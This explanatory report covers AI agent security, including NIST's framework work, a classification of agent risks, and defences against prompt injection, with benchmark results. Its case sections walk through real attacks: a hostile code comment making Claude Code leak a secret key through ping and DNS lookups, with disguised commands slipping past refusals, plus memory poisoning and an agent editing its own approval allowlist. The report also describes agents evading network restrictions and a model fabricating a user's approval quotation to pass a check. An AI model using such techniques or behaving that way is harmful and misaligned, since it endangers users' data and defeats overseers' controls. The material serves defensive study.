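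The Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, separately reviewed the filings and counted more than 80 substantive comments (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026, *Securing AI Agent Systems*). The most common position was that NIST should add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks instead of creating a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, all took this view. Filers also treated indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and did not consider a model's own resistance a sufficient defence. Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike argued for at least one deterministic enforcement layer outside the model.

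Filers most often recommended least privilege, isolation and checks while the agent runs. Several wanted human approval to depend on the stakes, and Docusign gave the example of an agent renewing a million-dollar contract with no checkpoint. Filers considered monitoring essential but immature. They also made several proposals for agent identities and for shared benchmarks and vulnerability databases.

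Filers regarded agents as different in kind from both ordinary software and chatbots, yet wanted no new framework. Boston Consulting Group's filing helps explain why. The firm wrote that the security question moves from what a model can generate to what a system may execute. Existing security frameworks already cover execution at length, so on this view much of what is needed to control agents already exists.

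The vocabulary is also converging. In its filing, Anthropic lists prompt injection, persistent memory poisoning and tool supply-chain risk as attack surfaces specific to agents. These closely match three of OWASP's headings.

How much this agreement means depends on who filed. Of the roughly 70 filers that Wallsten and Oh Lam list, about 40 are companies, most of which sell products in this market, and about a dozen are trade associations or industry coalitions. A handful are university groups, and California's privacy agency is the only regulator. The companies' recommendations often match their products. Okta sells identity management and wants agents to have "first-class digital identities". Elastic sells monitoring software and proposes an operations centre that watches agents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, prefers virtual machines to containers for isolation.

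Advice can be sound even when the company giving it has a commercial interest. Cognition has a good reason for its advice: containers share the kernel of the machine they run on, so one flaw in that kernel can expose them all. But when 40 companies recommend what they sell, their agreement is weaker evidence than 40 independent judgements would be. Agreement counts for more when it goes against the filer's commercial interest. The members of the Frontier Model Forum develop models, yet the Forum argues that defences inside the model are not enough. Even this admission benefits the members commercially, because it places part of the responsibility on the customers who deploy the models.

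A filing that supports a control is also not evidence that the filer uses it. The filings share terminology and one important assumption, that an attacker will sometimes fool the model. They do not establish whether the products have deterministic checks where they are needed.

### Where the filers disagree

The most important disagreement for design is over whether rules can control agents. BSA, a software trade association, listed four risks it considers unique to agents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, one is that agents' "non-deterministic behavior" makes them hard to control with rule-based security controls. Another is that agents switch between tools, which makes fixed policies hard to enforce. Both risks are in tension with the demand for a deterministic layer, which would rely on fixed rules.

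BSA's argument from non-determinism is weaker than its argument about tools. A rule that the email assistant may write only to people in the address book does not depend on predicting what the model will do. But if an agent can combine tools in ways its developer never expected, a list of permissions written in advance will be too wide for some tasks and too narrow for others.

Filers also differ on how far NIST should go. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, warns that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone meaningfully safer. Most of the trade associations want voluntary guidance, and some support this with economic forecasts. The Consumer Technology Association, for example, gives a figure of $450 to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030. These forecasts are a reason to want agents to succeed, but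 they don't show whether voluntary guidance would make agents secure.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) objects to securing agents one at a time. It cites a case in which interacting agents produced effects that none of their designers intended, including new malware. No single agent was the source, so monitoring each agent separately could not have revealed the problem. A framework that certifies individual components would miss it too. This objection is stronger than a complaint about missing controls, because adding controls to each agent would not answer it.

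### How an overlay adapts a control

The usual way to extend NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is to write an overlay, which adapts part of the catalogue to a particular technology. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance for implementers, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a scan.

NIST has no finished overlay for AI, but it has published an annotated outline of one for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify, such as software that screens job applicants (NIST, 2026). The drafters map known attacks on machine learning to controls in the catalogue. They assume the organisation already runs an ordinary security programme with NIST's moderate baseline of controls, then tailor the controls to predictive AI.

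One of the sample controls is AC-06, least privilege. The general version already applies to users and to programs acting on their behalf, so it covers agents too. The outline leaves that requirement unchanged and adds a discussion that applies least privilege to people and to "non-human identities", such as AI agents. The discussion suggests giving training pipelines and other services their own identities, not shared ones, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. Permissions are expected to change over the life of the system.

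That works for software that screens CVs, because its job changes little from day to day. An email assistant needs different permissions for different requests. A version of AC-06 for agents might let the assistant read the inbox while it prepares a summary and send a message only if the user's request calls for one, then revoke both permissions when the task ends. It would also have to require a fresh check at every call because, according to the Five Eyes guidance, attackers can exploit an old "allow" decision.

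NIST's outline gives eleven sample controls, which all add discussion. One also fills in a value, but none changes the underlying requirement. Six of the eleven are outside the moderate baseline, so the overlay's practical effect would come largely from which extra controls it selects. The reference monitor control, AC-25, is not among the samples or the further controls NIST proposed to include. NIST described the list as incomplete, and it was not written for agents, so an agent overlay could still add AC-25. Without AC-25, an organisation could follow the whole overlay and still have a path around its permission checks.

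*SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for federal systems in which agents delegate work to one another, reinterprets 20 of the catalogue's controls to apply to the agents themselves. For example, AC-5, separation of duties, might require one office clerk to enter a payment and another to approve it. *SentinelAgent* turns this control into a rule that at least two agents must take part in any high-impact operation.

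The translated control still requires two parties, but it may no longer serve its purpose. Two clerks are unlikely to fall for the same trick at the same moment, but two agents that run the same model and read the same invoice may well both follow an instruction hidden in it. For AC-5 to work, the second agent would have to be independent in a way that matters, for example by never seeing the invoice's free text, or be replaced by a person or a fixed rule.

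Different readers of the catalogue even choose different controls. *SentinelAgent* leaves out protection against denial of service, which it treats as a network infrastructure issue that doesn't involve agents. NIST's outline includes it for predictive AI, and the Five Eyes guidance warns of "sponge" attacks that use up an agent's computing power or its allowance of tool calls.

### How far NIST has got

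NIST aimed to publish a first draft overlay early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target for the first drafts to the third quarter of that fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. It planned to cover agents in the last of five volumes and to finish the series in 2027, if resources allowed. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project page still offered only the January outline for download. It listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed uses, with no draft for either.

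The update changed the name of NIST's project to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September had required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Anyone looking for the agent overlay now needs to search for both terms.

NIST's other work on agents has moved faster. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. A concept paper from a related project on identity drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST published the resulting design principles on a blog on 27 October and acknowledges that current standards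 and technology do not fully meet them. NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, its general guidance on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST (2025) had earlier released a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI in general.

| Work | Published | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Control overlays | Outline for predictive AI, January 2026 | Public drafts, with agents in the last volume |
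| Summary of responses on agent security | AI 800-5, May 2026 | |
| Agent identity | Ten design principles, October 2026 | Demonstrations and a practice guide |
| Incidents caused by agents | Ten voluntary practices for training and evaluation, October 2026 | A revised SP 800-61 and guidance on incidents involving agents |
| Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Final version |

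None of this gives an organisation a list of controls that an auditor can check one by one, as an agent overlay would. Until NIST publishes an overlay, an organisation that wants to apply SP 800-53 to an agent has to adapt the controls itself and may make mistakes, such as letting two agents approve each other's payments.

### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The practical reason to extend the old frameworks is that organisations already have the staff, procedures and auditors for them. The Five Eyes agencies add that AI systems run on ordinary software and hardware and communicate over ordinary networks, so they face many of the same threats as other IT. The more an organisation builds AI into its work, the less sense a separate discipline makes. CISA (2026) put alignment with existing cybersecurity frameworks first in its summary of the guidance.

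Gekker and colleagues show what such an extension could look like in risk management. They keep the familiar steps, such as defining the scope, analysing risks, designing controls and monitoring, and add agent-specific work to each. When defining the scope, for instance, the organisation would write down which decisions the agent may make and when a person must step in. Risk analysis would cover how the agent forms and revises its plans over time as well as its individual outputs. When designing controls, the organisation would name capabilities that trigger extra oversight, such as changing a system's configuration or creating further agents.

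Supporters of extending the old frameworks concede that the fit is poor in places. The Five Eyes agencies write that governance designed for people does not always carry over to autonomous agents. NIST's report on its incident-response workshop, which MeriTalk quotes, warns that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* takes the middle position that agent security is not entirely separate from computer security but needs a change in thinking.

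For a single agent with known tools, extending the existing catalogue looks like the better choice. SpAIware needed an untrusted document, a writable store and a way to send data out. The catalogue already has controls on inputs, access and outgoing data, but no instruction to apply them to an agent's memory. The case for something new is stronger where many agents interact, because the catalogue mainly assigns controls to components, and the Future of Life Institute objects that the harm cannot be attributed to any single component. The Five Eyes agencies partly address this objection by recommending methods that analyse a whole system. An overlay for multi-agent systems would also have to analyse the whole system, and NIST has not yet shown how it would do so.

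Both routes lead to a standard, which can favour the firm whose design it adopts. Wallsten and Oh Lam found only one filer that directly raised the effect on competition. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers, for whom compliance costs are a heavier burden. Wallsten and Oh Lam do not see a major danger at present of one company dictating the framework, because the filers work at many layers of the market and no layer is concentrated enough to allow it.

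They worry more about how standards are set. Several companies are promoting their own approaches to agent identity, and whichever one NIST chooses will become the default that everyone else has to follow. Making the standard voluntary would not help much, because courts could use it to judge negligence, government buyers could require it and insurers could base their terms on it. The same would apply to a certification scheme or to the compulsory enforcement layer that many filers want.

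The risk depends on what the standard specifies. If it requires a result, for example that no message is sent to an unapproved recipient, firms can meet it with different designs, although testing those designs takes more work than checking for a particular product. Identity standards leave less room for different designs. Agents from different companies have to recognise one another's credentials, so one format has to be chosen over the others.

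## Telling established risks from agent-specific ones

Whether NIST can extend its existing catalogue to agents depends on how many of their risks already exist in other software. Some flaws in agents could occur in any program. Others are familiar but do more damage once a stranger's text can trigger them, and a few seem to have no good counterpart in ordinary software. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, limit their survey of 128 papers to risks "unique to, or significantly amplified in" agents. Anyone securing a product needs to separate those two groups, because amplified risks have known remedies that may not exist for unique ones.

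### A test of two questions

The following test, which does not come from any published framework, sorts a harm by what would have prevented it.

1. Would the harm remain possible if the model followed only its user's legitimate instructions? If so, the risk is inherited.
2. If not, would a known control outside the model, with a policy that someone could have written in advance, have stopped the harm? If so, the risk is amplified and the remedy is known. If not, the risk is agent-specific.

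We can answer the first question by asking what could still go wrong if the model were perfectly obedient, ignored strangers' text and had no aims of its own. Those risks are a matter for ordinary software security. A control counts for the second question only if someone could have written its policy before the task began, without knowing what the user would ask or what the agent would find.

The test applies to each harm separately, because one attack can cause several. The address-book rule would stop a hostile email from making the email assistant forward password resets to a stranger, so that risk is amplified. The same email might also make the assistant leave one decision out of the summary for Priya. That risk is agent-specific because no sandbox or recipient rule can distinguish a faithful summary from a doctored one.

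The test also works when there is no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. Obedient agents would not have done this, and a rule limiting the service to package downloads would have closed that route, so the risk counts as amplified. Such a rule is hard to enforce across a large shared service.

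### Inherited: a service without a login

Before version 1.0.216, the open-source coding agent OpenCode automatically started a web server on the developer's machine that accepted commands without checking who sent them. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22812 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, any other program on the machine or any website could use the server to run commands with the developer's privileges. The attack bypassed the model, so even a perfectly obedient model would not have prevented it. NVD classifies the flaw as missing authentication, a category that applies to any software.

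Langflow, a tool for building agents, had a similar flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-3248 Detail* records that a remote attacker could run code on it without logging in, and that CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Perplexity's response to NIST, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes another attack that took over a local agent after a single click, without involving the model's behaviour.

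Such flaws are common among servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent an MCP greeting to 28,715 candidate servers they had found through search engines for internet-connected systems. Of the 7,973 that answered correctly, 40.55 per cent offered their tools to anyone. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one let anyone look up more than 5,000 records in a company's internal customer database, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

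*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with 91.8 per cent of the servers it tested lacking OAuth, a standard method of granting access to an account. The two figures measure different things, since a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, about 70 per cent of servers lacked OAuth, including those that used keys. More worryingly, *Exposed by Design* found 687 cases of a tool that let callers run shell commands with no access control.

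MCP's history may explain some of this. It started as a way to connect programs on one machine, and its first specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Missing authentication has the same remedy here as in any other web service, and progress on prompt injection would not fix it.

### Amplified: leaking a key with ping

In 2025 Johann Rehberger, who also discovered SpAIware, found a way to steal secrets through Claude Code. He describes the attack in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. The agent could read files in the developer's project without asking, but normally needed approval to run a shell command. A short list of supposedly harmless commands was exempt, including ping, which checks whether another computer is reachable.

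Before it can contact a computer by name, ping has to look up the computer's address. The lookup request ends up at a server run by whoever owns the domain. The attack used this to send out data:

1. A developer asks Claude Code to review code that contains a hostile instruction.
2. The instruction makes the model read a secret key from the project's settings file.
3. The model runs ping on a computer name that contains the key and ends in the attacker's domain.
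4. The address lookup carries the key to the attacker's server, and the developer never sees a request for approval.

The model refused direct requests for the settings file, so Rehberger disguised them with text-processing commands. It also refused to contact domains known for security testing, but accepted an unfamiliar one. Rehberger had earlier asked Claude Code to search the exempt commands for ones an attacker could abuse, and it had identified ping and three others.

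Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested requiring approval for all four commands. Anthropic reported a fix on 6 June. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

The risk was specific to agents, because an obedient model would never have run the command. But a known control would have stopped it. The approval check worked as written, but its list of exceptions was wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest restricting ping and similar commands to trusted or user-approved domains. Anthropic could have written that rule in advance, because reviewing code rarely requires contacting an unknown server.

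Attackers hid data in DNS lookups long before agents existed, but agents gave them a new way to start the attack. A comment in a source file used to do nothing unless a person acted on it, but now an agent that reads the comment may run a command on the developer's machine.

### Agent-specific: instructions that the task needs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running by following its setup guide. The guide says to install some packages, download a file from the project's website and run a script. An attacker who can edit the guide adds a second download, which sabotages the finished program.

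On the first question, the risk is not inherited. The developer told the agent to follow the guide but authorised a normal setup, not sabotage, so an agent that kept to those wishes would skip the extra step. On the second question, a rule against downloads would stop the setup as well as the attack. A list of approved websites would work if someone already knew what the project needed, but finding that out was part of the agent's job. The sabotage is therefore agent-specific. Password theft by the same route is only an amplified risk, because a sandbox containing no passwords would still protect the developer's accounts.

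Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested ten defences on tasks of this kind. Each of their 60 tasks includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow, such as "Please log in first" on a checkout page. They argue that earlier benchmarks made defences look better than they are. In AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. A defence can do well there by keeping the agent to its first plan and making it ignore every instruction it finds. On AgentDyn, almost all of the ten defences either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

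CaMeL, a defence that fixes the agent's plan using only the user's request, had the most extreme result. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark paper, notes that no attacks on CaMeL succeeded in AgentDyn, but CaMeL also completed no tasks, whichever model it used. This result may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL. *AutoDojo* did not repeat the test, explaining that CaMeL needs extensive policies tailored to each set of tasks. It also classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified, so a policy based on the request alone might work for those.

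Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, think the problem should not be defined as instructions hidden in data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund if the department head did approve it, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false. They also wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed only in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, while the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. Two injection classifiers that saw only the emails distinguished the versions about as well as chance, because whether the assistant should reply depended on what its user had asked for, which was not in the email.

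They give what they call an informal argument that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, and an agent that rejects all such claims will also reject true ones.

The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim when it has to decide. If the department keeps its approvals in a database that outsiders cannot change, ordinary code can look up the refund before paying it. The refund is then an amplified risk, because the company can write the rule in advance. The argument is stronger for the setup guide, since there may be no independent record of which steps are genuine.

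*On Task, Off Track* (2026) sensibly suggests that outside content may guide a task but cannot authorise a departure from it. To apply this standard to the setup guide, someone still has to decide whether the second download is guidance or a departure.

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, including SpAIware and the ping attack, to identify which established security principles each violated. It calls the cases recent and representative but does not explain how it selected them. Rehberger, one of its co-authors, originally reported ten of the eleven.

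The paper's summary table sometimes differs from its discussion of each case in the text, so the counts below show both.

| Principle | What it requires | Violations in the paper's table | Violations in its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not leak to untrusted places | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each component has only the access it needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | The reference monitor checks every request | 3 | 4 |
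| TCB tamper resistance | Attackers cannot take over or alter the trusted components | 2 | 3 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by users, administrators and developers | 2 | 1 |

The differences come from three cases. For SpAIware, only the text lists a violation of least privilege, because ChatGPT could contact any server at any time. For an attack on Cursor, a code editor, the text lists four principles and the table lists two. For an attack on ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent, only the table includes the human weak link. Even experts can classify the same case differently within one paper. Both counts rank the principles in the same order, so using either to set priorities would lead to much the same conclusions.

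The paper's finding that all eleven attacks violated secure information flow is less informative than it looks. The paper defines the principle as preventing leaks of sensitive information, but it counts one attack on Devin as a violation because the agent accepted instructions from an unknown source. On that reading, all eleven attacks violate the principle simply because they used indirect prompt injection.

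Under the two-question test, none of the eleven risks is inherited, because every attack required the model to act on hostile text. This result reflects which cases the paper collected and is not evidence of how common inherited flaws are.

Several of the attacks involve amplified risks with fairly simple remedies. The coding agent Amp could edit its own settings file, so an injection made it add the attacker's commands to the list that ran without approval. Preventing the agent from changing that file would have stopped this. In another attack, a command-line tool printed control codes supplied by the attacker, and the terminal executed them. Software between the model and the terminal could have removed the codes.

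The attack on ChatGPT Operator is harder to prevent. A malicious page on the code-sharing site GitHub led the agent to the attacker's website. Instructions there directed the agent to open a settings page on another site where the user was logged in, copy the user's personal details and paste them into a text box. A browsing agent might have to take the same steps to fill in a legitimate form. The paper rejects asking the user to confirm every page visit, because users may lack the patience or expertise to judge each one. It considers sandboxing and information flow control better approaches, but says that building them for models remains an open problem.

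### Where the old principles stop fitting

Christodorescu and colleagues identify four difficulties in applying established security principles to agents. One is that the trusted computing base (TCB) becomes probabilistic if it includes a model. A processor's no-execute bit marks part of memory as data, and the processor never runs anything stored there. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a rule so strictly. A deterministic check avoids this problem, but someone still has to specify what it allows.

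The code should allow different actions for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to write in that issue's comment box and needs no other access to the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. Nobody could have written either policy before knowing what the user would ask for.

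It can also be unclear where to place the check. Android can control access to the phone's location because a call to the location service has an obvious meaning. A browsing agent may produce only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish one that pays a bill from one that closes a window. A rule such as "make no payments" is clear, but the software may have no single place to enforce it. The ping attack also exploited the difference between how an action looks and what it does, since the approval check treated the command as a harmless network test when its effect was to send data. ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents, checks the web requests that clicks produce rather than the clicks themselves, because the requests show more clearly what the agent is doing.

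The last difficulty is that users sometimes welcome new instructions. An agent asked to summarise a GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another and summarise both. The user would probably be pleased, even though text on a web page changed the task.

For many products, developers can address two of these difficulties by keeping the model out of the TCB and giving agents tools with clear meanings, such as "send payment". Changing policies and useful outside instructions are harder, and they make each other worse, because each new instruction that an agent rightly accepts may require access that the original policy did not include.

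Researchers disagree about how much of the old approach to security still works for agents. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026), in *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information*, told NIST that current security models are inadequate for autonomous agents, partly because an agent's risk depends on who is using it and for what, which is hard to predict. Li and colleagues, writing for Perplexity, believe that the old principles still apply but that many of the mechanisms built on them don't fit. For instance, desktop security assumes that most users act in good faith, that the fear of being caught deters many others and that people work slowly, whereas agents act at machine speed.

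The cases above favour Perplexity's position. A login check would have fixed OpenCode and a tighter rule would have fixed Claude Code, both using decades-old principles. But the setup guide case gives some support to Greenstadt and colleagues, because least privilege helps little when nobody knows in advance what the task requires.

### SQL injection

Security engineers often explain prompt injection by comparing it to an older problem, and each comparison suggests a different remedy.

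SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and inserts the answer into a database command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a value even if it contains SQL.

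Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection explains how an attack gets in, since an email assistant also combines a trusted request with a stranger's text. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. He makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. A database processes commands and data in different ways, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV with a hidden order to approve the candidate, nothing inside the model firmly separates that order from the recruiter's request.

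David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. The article recommends safeguards outside the model to limit the damage, and says that a language model may not suit a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, but treats separating instructions from data in a model as an unsolved research problem. Neither source claims that prompt injection has an equivalent of the parameterised query today.

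Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough. A website should never run a visitor's name as a command, but a user may want an agent to follow the instructions in a setup guide. Data can also mislead a model without containing any instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues give the case of a tool description that includes a poisoned example of how to use the tool. The model may copy the attacker's values into its own tool call.

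According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many unprotected websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. The same could happen with prompt injection if companies add language models to most of their software before they plan for such attacks.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less authority than it does. Suppose a program can write to a company's billing file, and a user who can't write to that file tells the program to save its output there. The program overwrites the bills. The term goes back to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. The usual remedy is to check the user's permissions instead of the program's.

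David C, who calls language models "inherently confusable", prefers this comparison over the one with SQL injection because it focuses attention on what the agent can do. The comparison also explains why an attacker doesn't need a password to misuse the email assistant, which already has access to the inbox.

Writers disagree on which attacks the term covers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* uses it only when an agent gives its user access the user isn't supposed to have. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salary and the agent retrieves the figures using its administrator access. Under the two-question test, this counts as amplified, because running the query with the employee's permissions would stop it. The hostile email doesn't fit this narrower definition, because the assistant's user is allowed to read the password-reset emails.

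An agent's confusion can also differ from the classic case, in which the program is confused about which person it is acting for. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an agent may instead be unsure what its user meant. If the user asks it to read a web page, the agent cannot reliably tell whether an instruction on that page is part of the request. Checking the user's permissions does not help, because the user is allowed to do what the attacker wants.

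David C endorses a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This would stop the hostile email from working, since a stranger has no right to search the inbox. But the assistant could no longer search for the other emails about the offsite or send Priya the summary. The rule is safe, but it works best for tasks where the agent can finish everything sensitive before it reads anything from outside.

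### Dynamic code loading

Many programs load and run new code while working, as a browser does whenever a web page includes a script. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with an agent that picks up new instructions during a task. Following outside instructions is not a flaw in itself, just as running scripts is not a flaw in browsers, which would be far less useful without them.

It also suggests the remedy of letting the new code run but limiting what it can do. A website can specify which scripts a browser may load and confirm that they haven't changed since the developer approved them. Browsers also restrict scripts from reading other sites' data.

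Agents lack the two things that make this work. A browser usually knows which web address a script came from, but it is hard to trace where an instruction in a model's context came from. A browser can also confine a script with fixed rules, but there is no equivalent boundary inside a model. Training a model to give some sources priority over others works only with some probability. Signed documents could help with tracing, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a signature proves where a document came from, not that its contents are safe.

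A website's owner decides which scripts a page needs and can review them before publication, but an agent's user often gives an incomplete request and expects the agent to find the missing steps. Nobody has reviewed those steps before the agent reads them.

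## How far the model can be trusted to resist attack

When nobody can write the rules for a task in advance, as with the setup guide, the model has to provide some of the protection by recognising and ignoring bad instructions. Developers train models to do this and add classifiers to catch what the models miss. Both defences are probabilistic, so their value depends on how often they fail and whether an attacker can make them fail more often.

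### Defences in and around the model

The most direct defense is to train the model on attacks. The developer builds tasks in which an email, web page or tool result contains a planted instruction, then rewards the model for finishing the user's task without following it. Because training changes the model's weights, it adds no extra step when the agent runs. But the model learns only from the attacks in its training, and it may still follow one that looks different. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that finds more attacks automatically. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing, and uses it to make other models more robust. The company says its latest models score so well on the usual robustness tests that those tests leave little room to measure further improvement.

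A related kind of training teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, the user's request second, and text from tools last. The harness labels each part of the context, and the model should follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. The hierarchy also fails when hostile text arrives with a high rank, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the employee pasted in the attacker's prompt. And it doesn't determine whether the model should run the extra download in the setup guide, because the download doesn't obviously conflict with the request to follow the guide.

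Developers can also mark untrusted text, such as an email, without retraining the model. The harness puts markers around the text or encodes it in a recognisable way, and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything marked as data. Some developers repeat the user's request after the email so that the model reads it last. These methods are easy to add, but the model can still follow an instruction inside the markers, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that persistent attackers have consistently made models do so.

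Classifiers work beside the model, and developers can put them in several places:

- An input classifier checks an email or web page before the model acts on it. It may not know what the user asked for, which defeated the two that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested.
- An output classifier checks the model's answer or its proposed tool call. It can catch an attack whose wording is new, but will tend to miss a harmful action that looks routine.
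- An activation classifier checks the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. These may carry signs of an attack that the output does not, but an attacker who can influence the model's processing may be able to influence those signs too.

Good classifiers can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker given 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0 per cent for the model alone, 7.6 per cent with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4 per cent with its improved ones.

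Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, describes two layers of defense. Classifiers that the company calls probes inspect tool results for injected instructions, and another classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode and argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. How much the second layer adds depends on how often both layers miss the same attacks. If each layer misses a tenth of attacks, one attack in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but it could be as many as one in ten when their mistakes overlap.

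A check can also fail because it relies on information the model supplies. Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation the user had never written when a destructive operation needed the user's explicit approval. Such workarounds occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions Anthropic monitored, and no outside attacker was involved.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

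Researchers used to test a new defence mostly against a fixed collection of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which they instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences, ranging from carefully worded prompts to specially trained models and attack detectors. They got past defences that had looked strong in their original tests. The title refers to the attacker's main advantage, which is being able to study a defence after the defender has committed to its design, and to keep trying.

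The result changed what counts as evidence that a defence works. If old attacks rarely succeed, that shows only that the defence stops those attacks, and an attacker has no reason to keep using them. Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that attackers repeatedly evaded defences built into those models. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues in its system card when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

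The card also reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Gray Swan runs an automated attacker called Shade against Claude models on 40 coding scenarios. Shade succeeded in 2.68 per cent of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 without injection probes. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts on the same scenarios.

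Anthropic considers the stronger attacker a useful stress test but not a realistic opponent, because it practised on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. But the test with the original attacker is lenient in one respect, because Gray Swan trained that attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, while a real attacker can practise on the current model.

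### Results in late 2026

Gray Swan also maintains a fixed test of 1,804 attacks that people wrote in public competitions and that worked on several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 is 0.1 per cent after one attempt, 0.7 per cent after 10 and 1.0 per cent after 15. For Opus 5, an earlier model, it is 4.8 per cent after 15. Among other companies' models in that comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2 per cent, and most other models were between 24 and 53 per cent.

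Google has since caught up. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives results from Gray Swan's new risk tracker. Two versions of Gemini 4 were the least likely to be compromised across 15 attacks, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, with Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model whose weights anyone can download, was the most vulnerable at 94.3 per cent. A company that chooses an open model for cost or privacy may therefore depend much more on limits outside the model.

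The next table shows Fable 5.1's results in Anthropic's other tests. Computer use means operating a graphical interface with clicks and keystrokes. The added safeguards were the full auto mode in the browser tests and the injection probes in the others.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without added safeguards | Successful attempts, with them | Scenarios breached, without and with |
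|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

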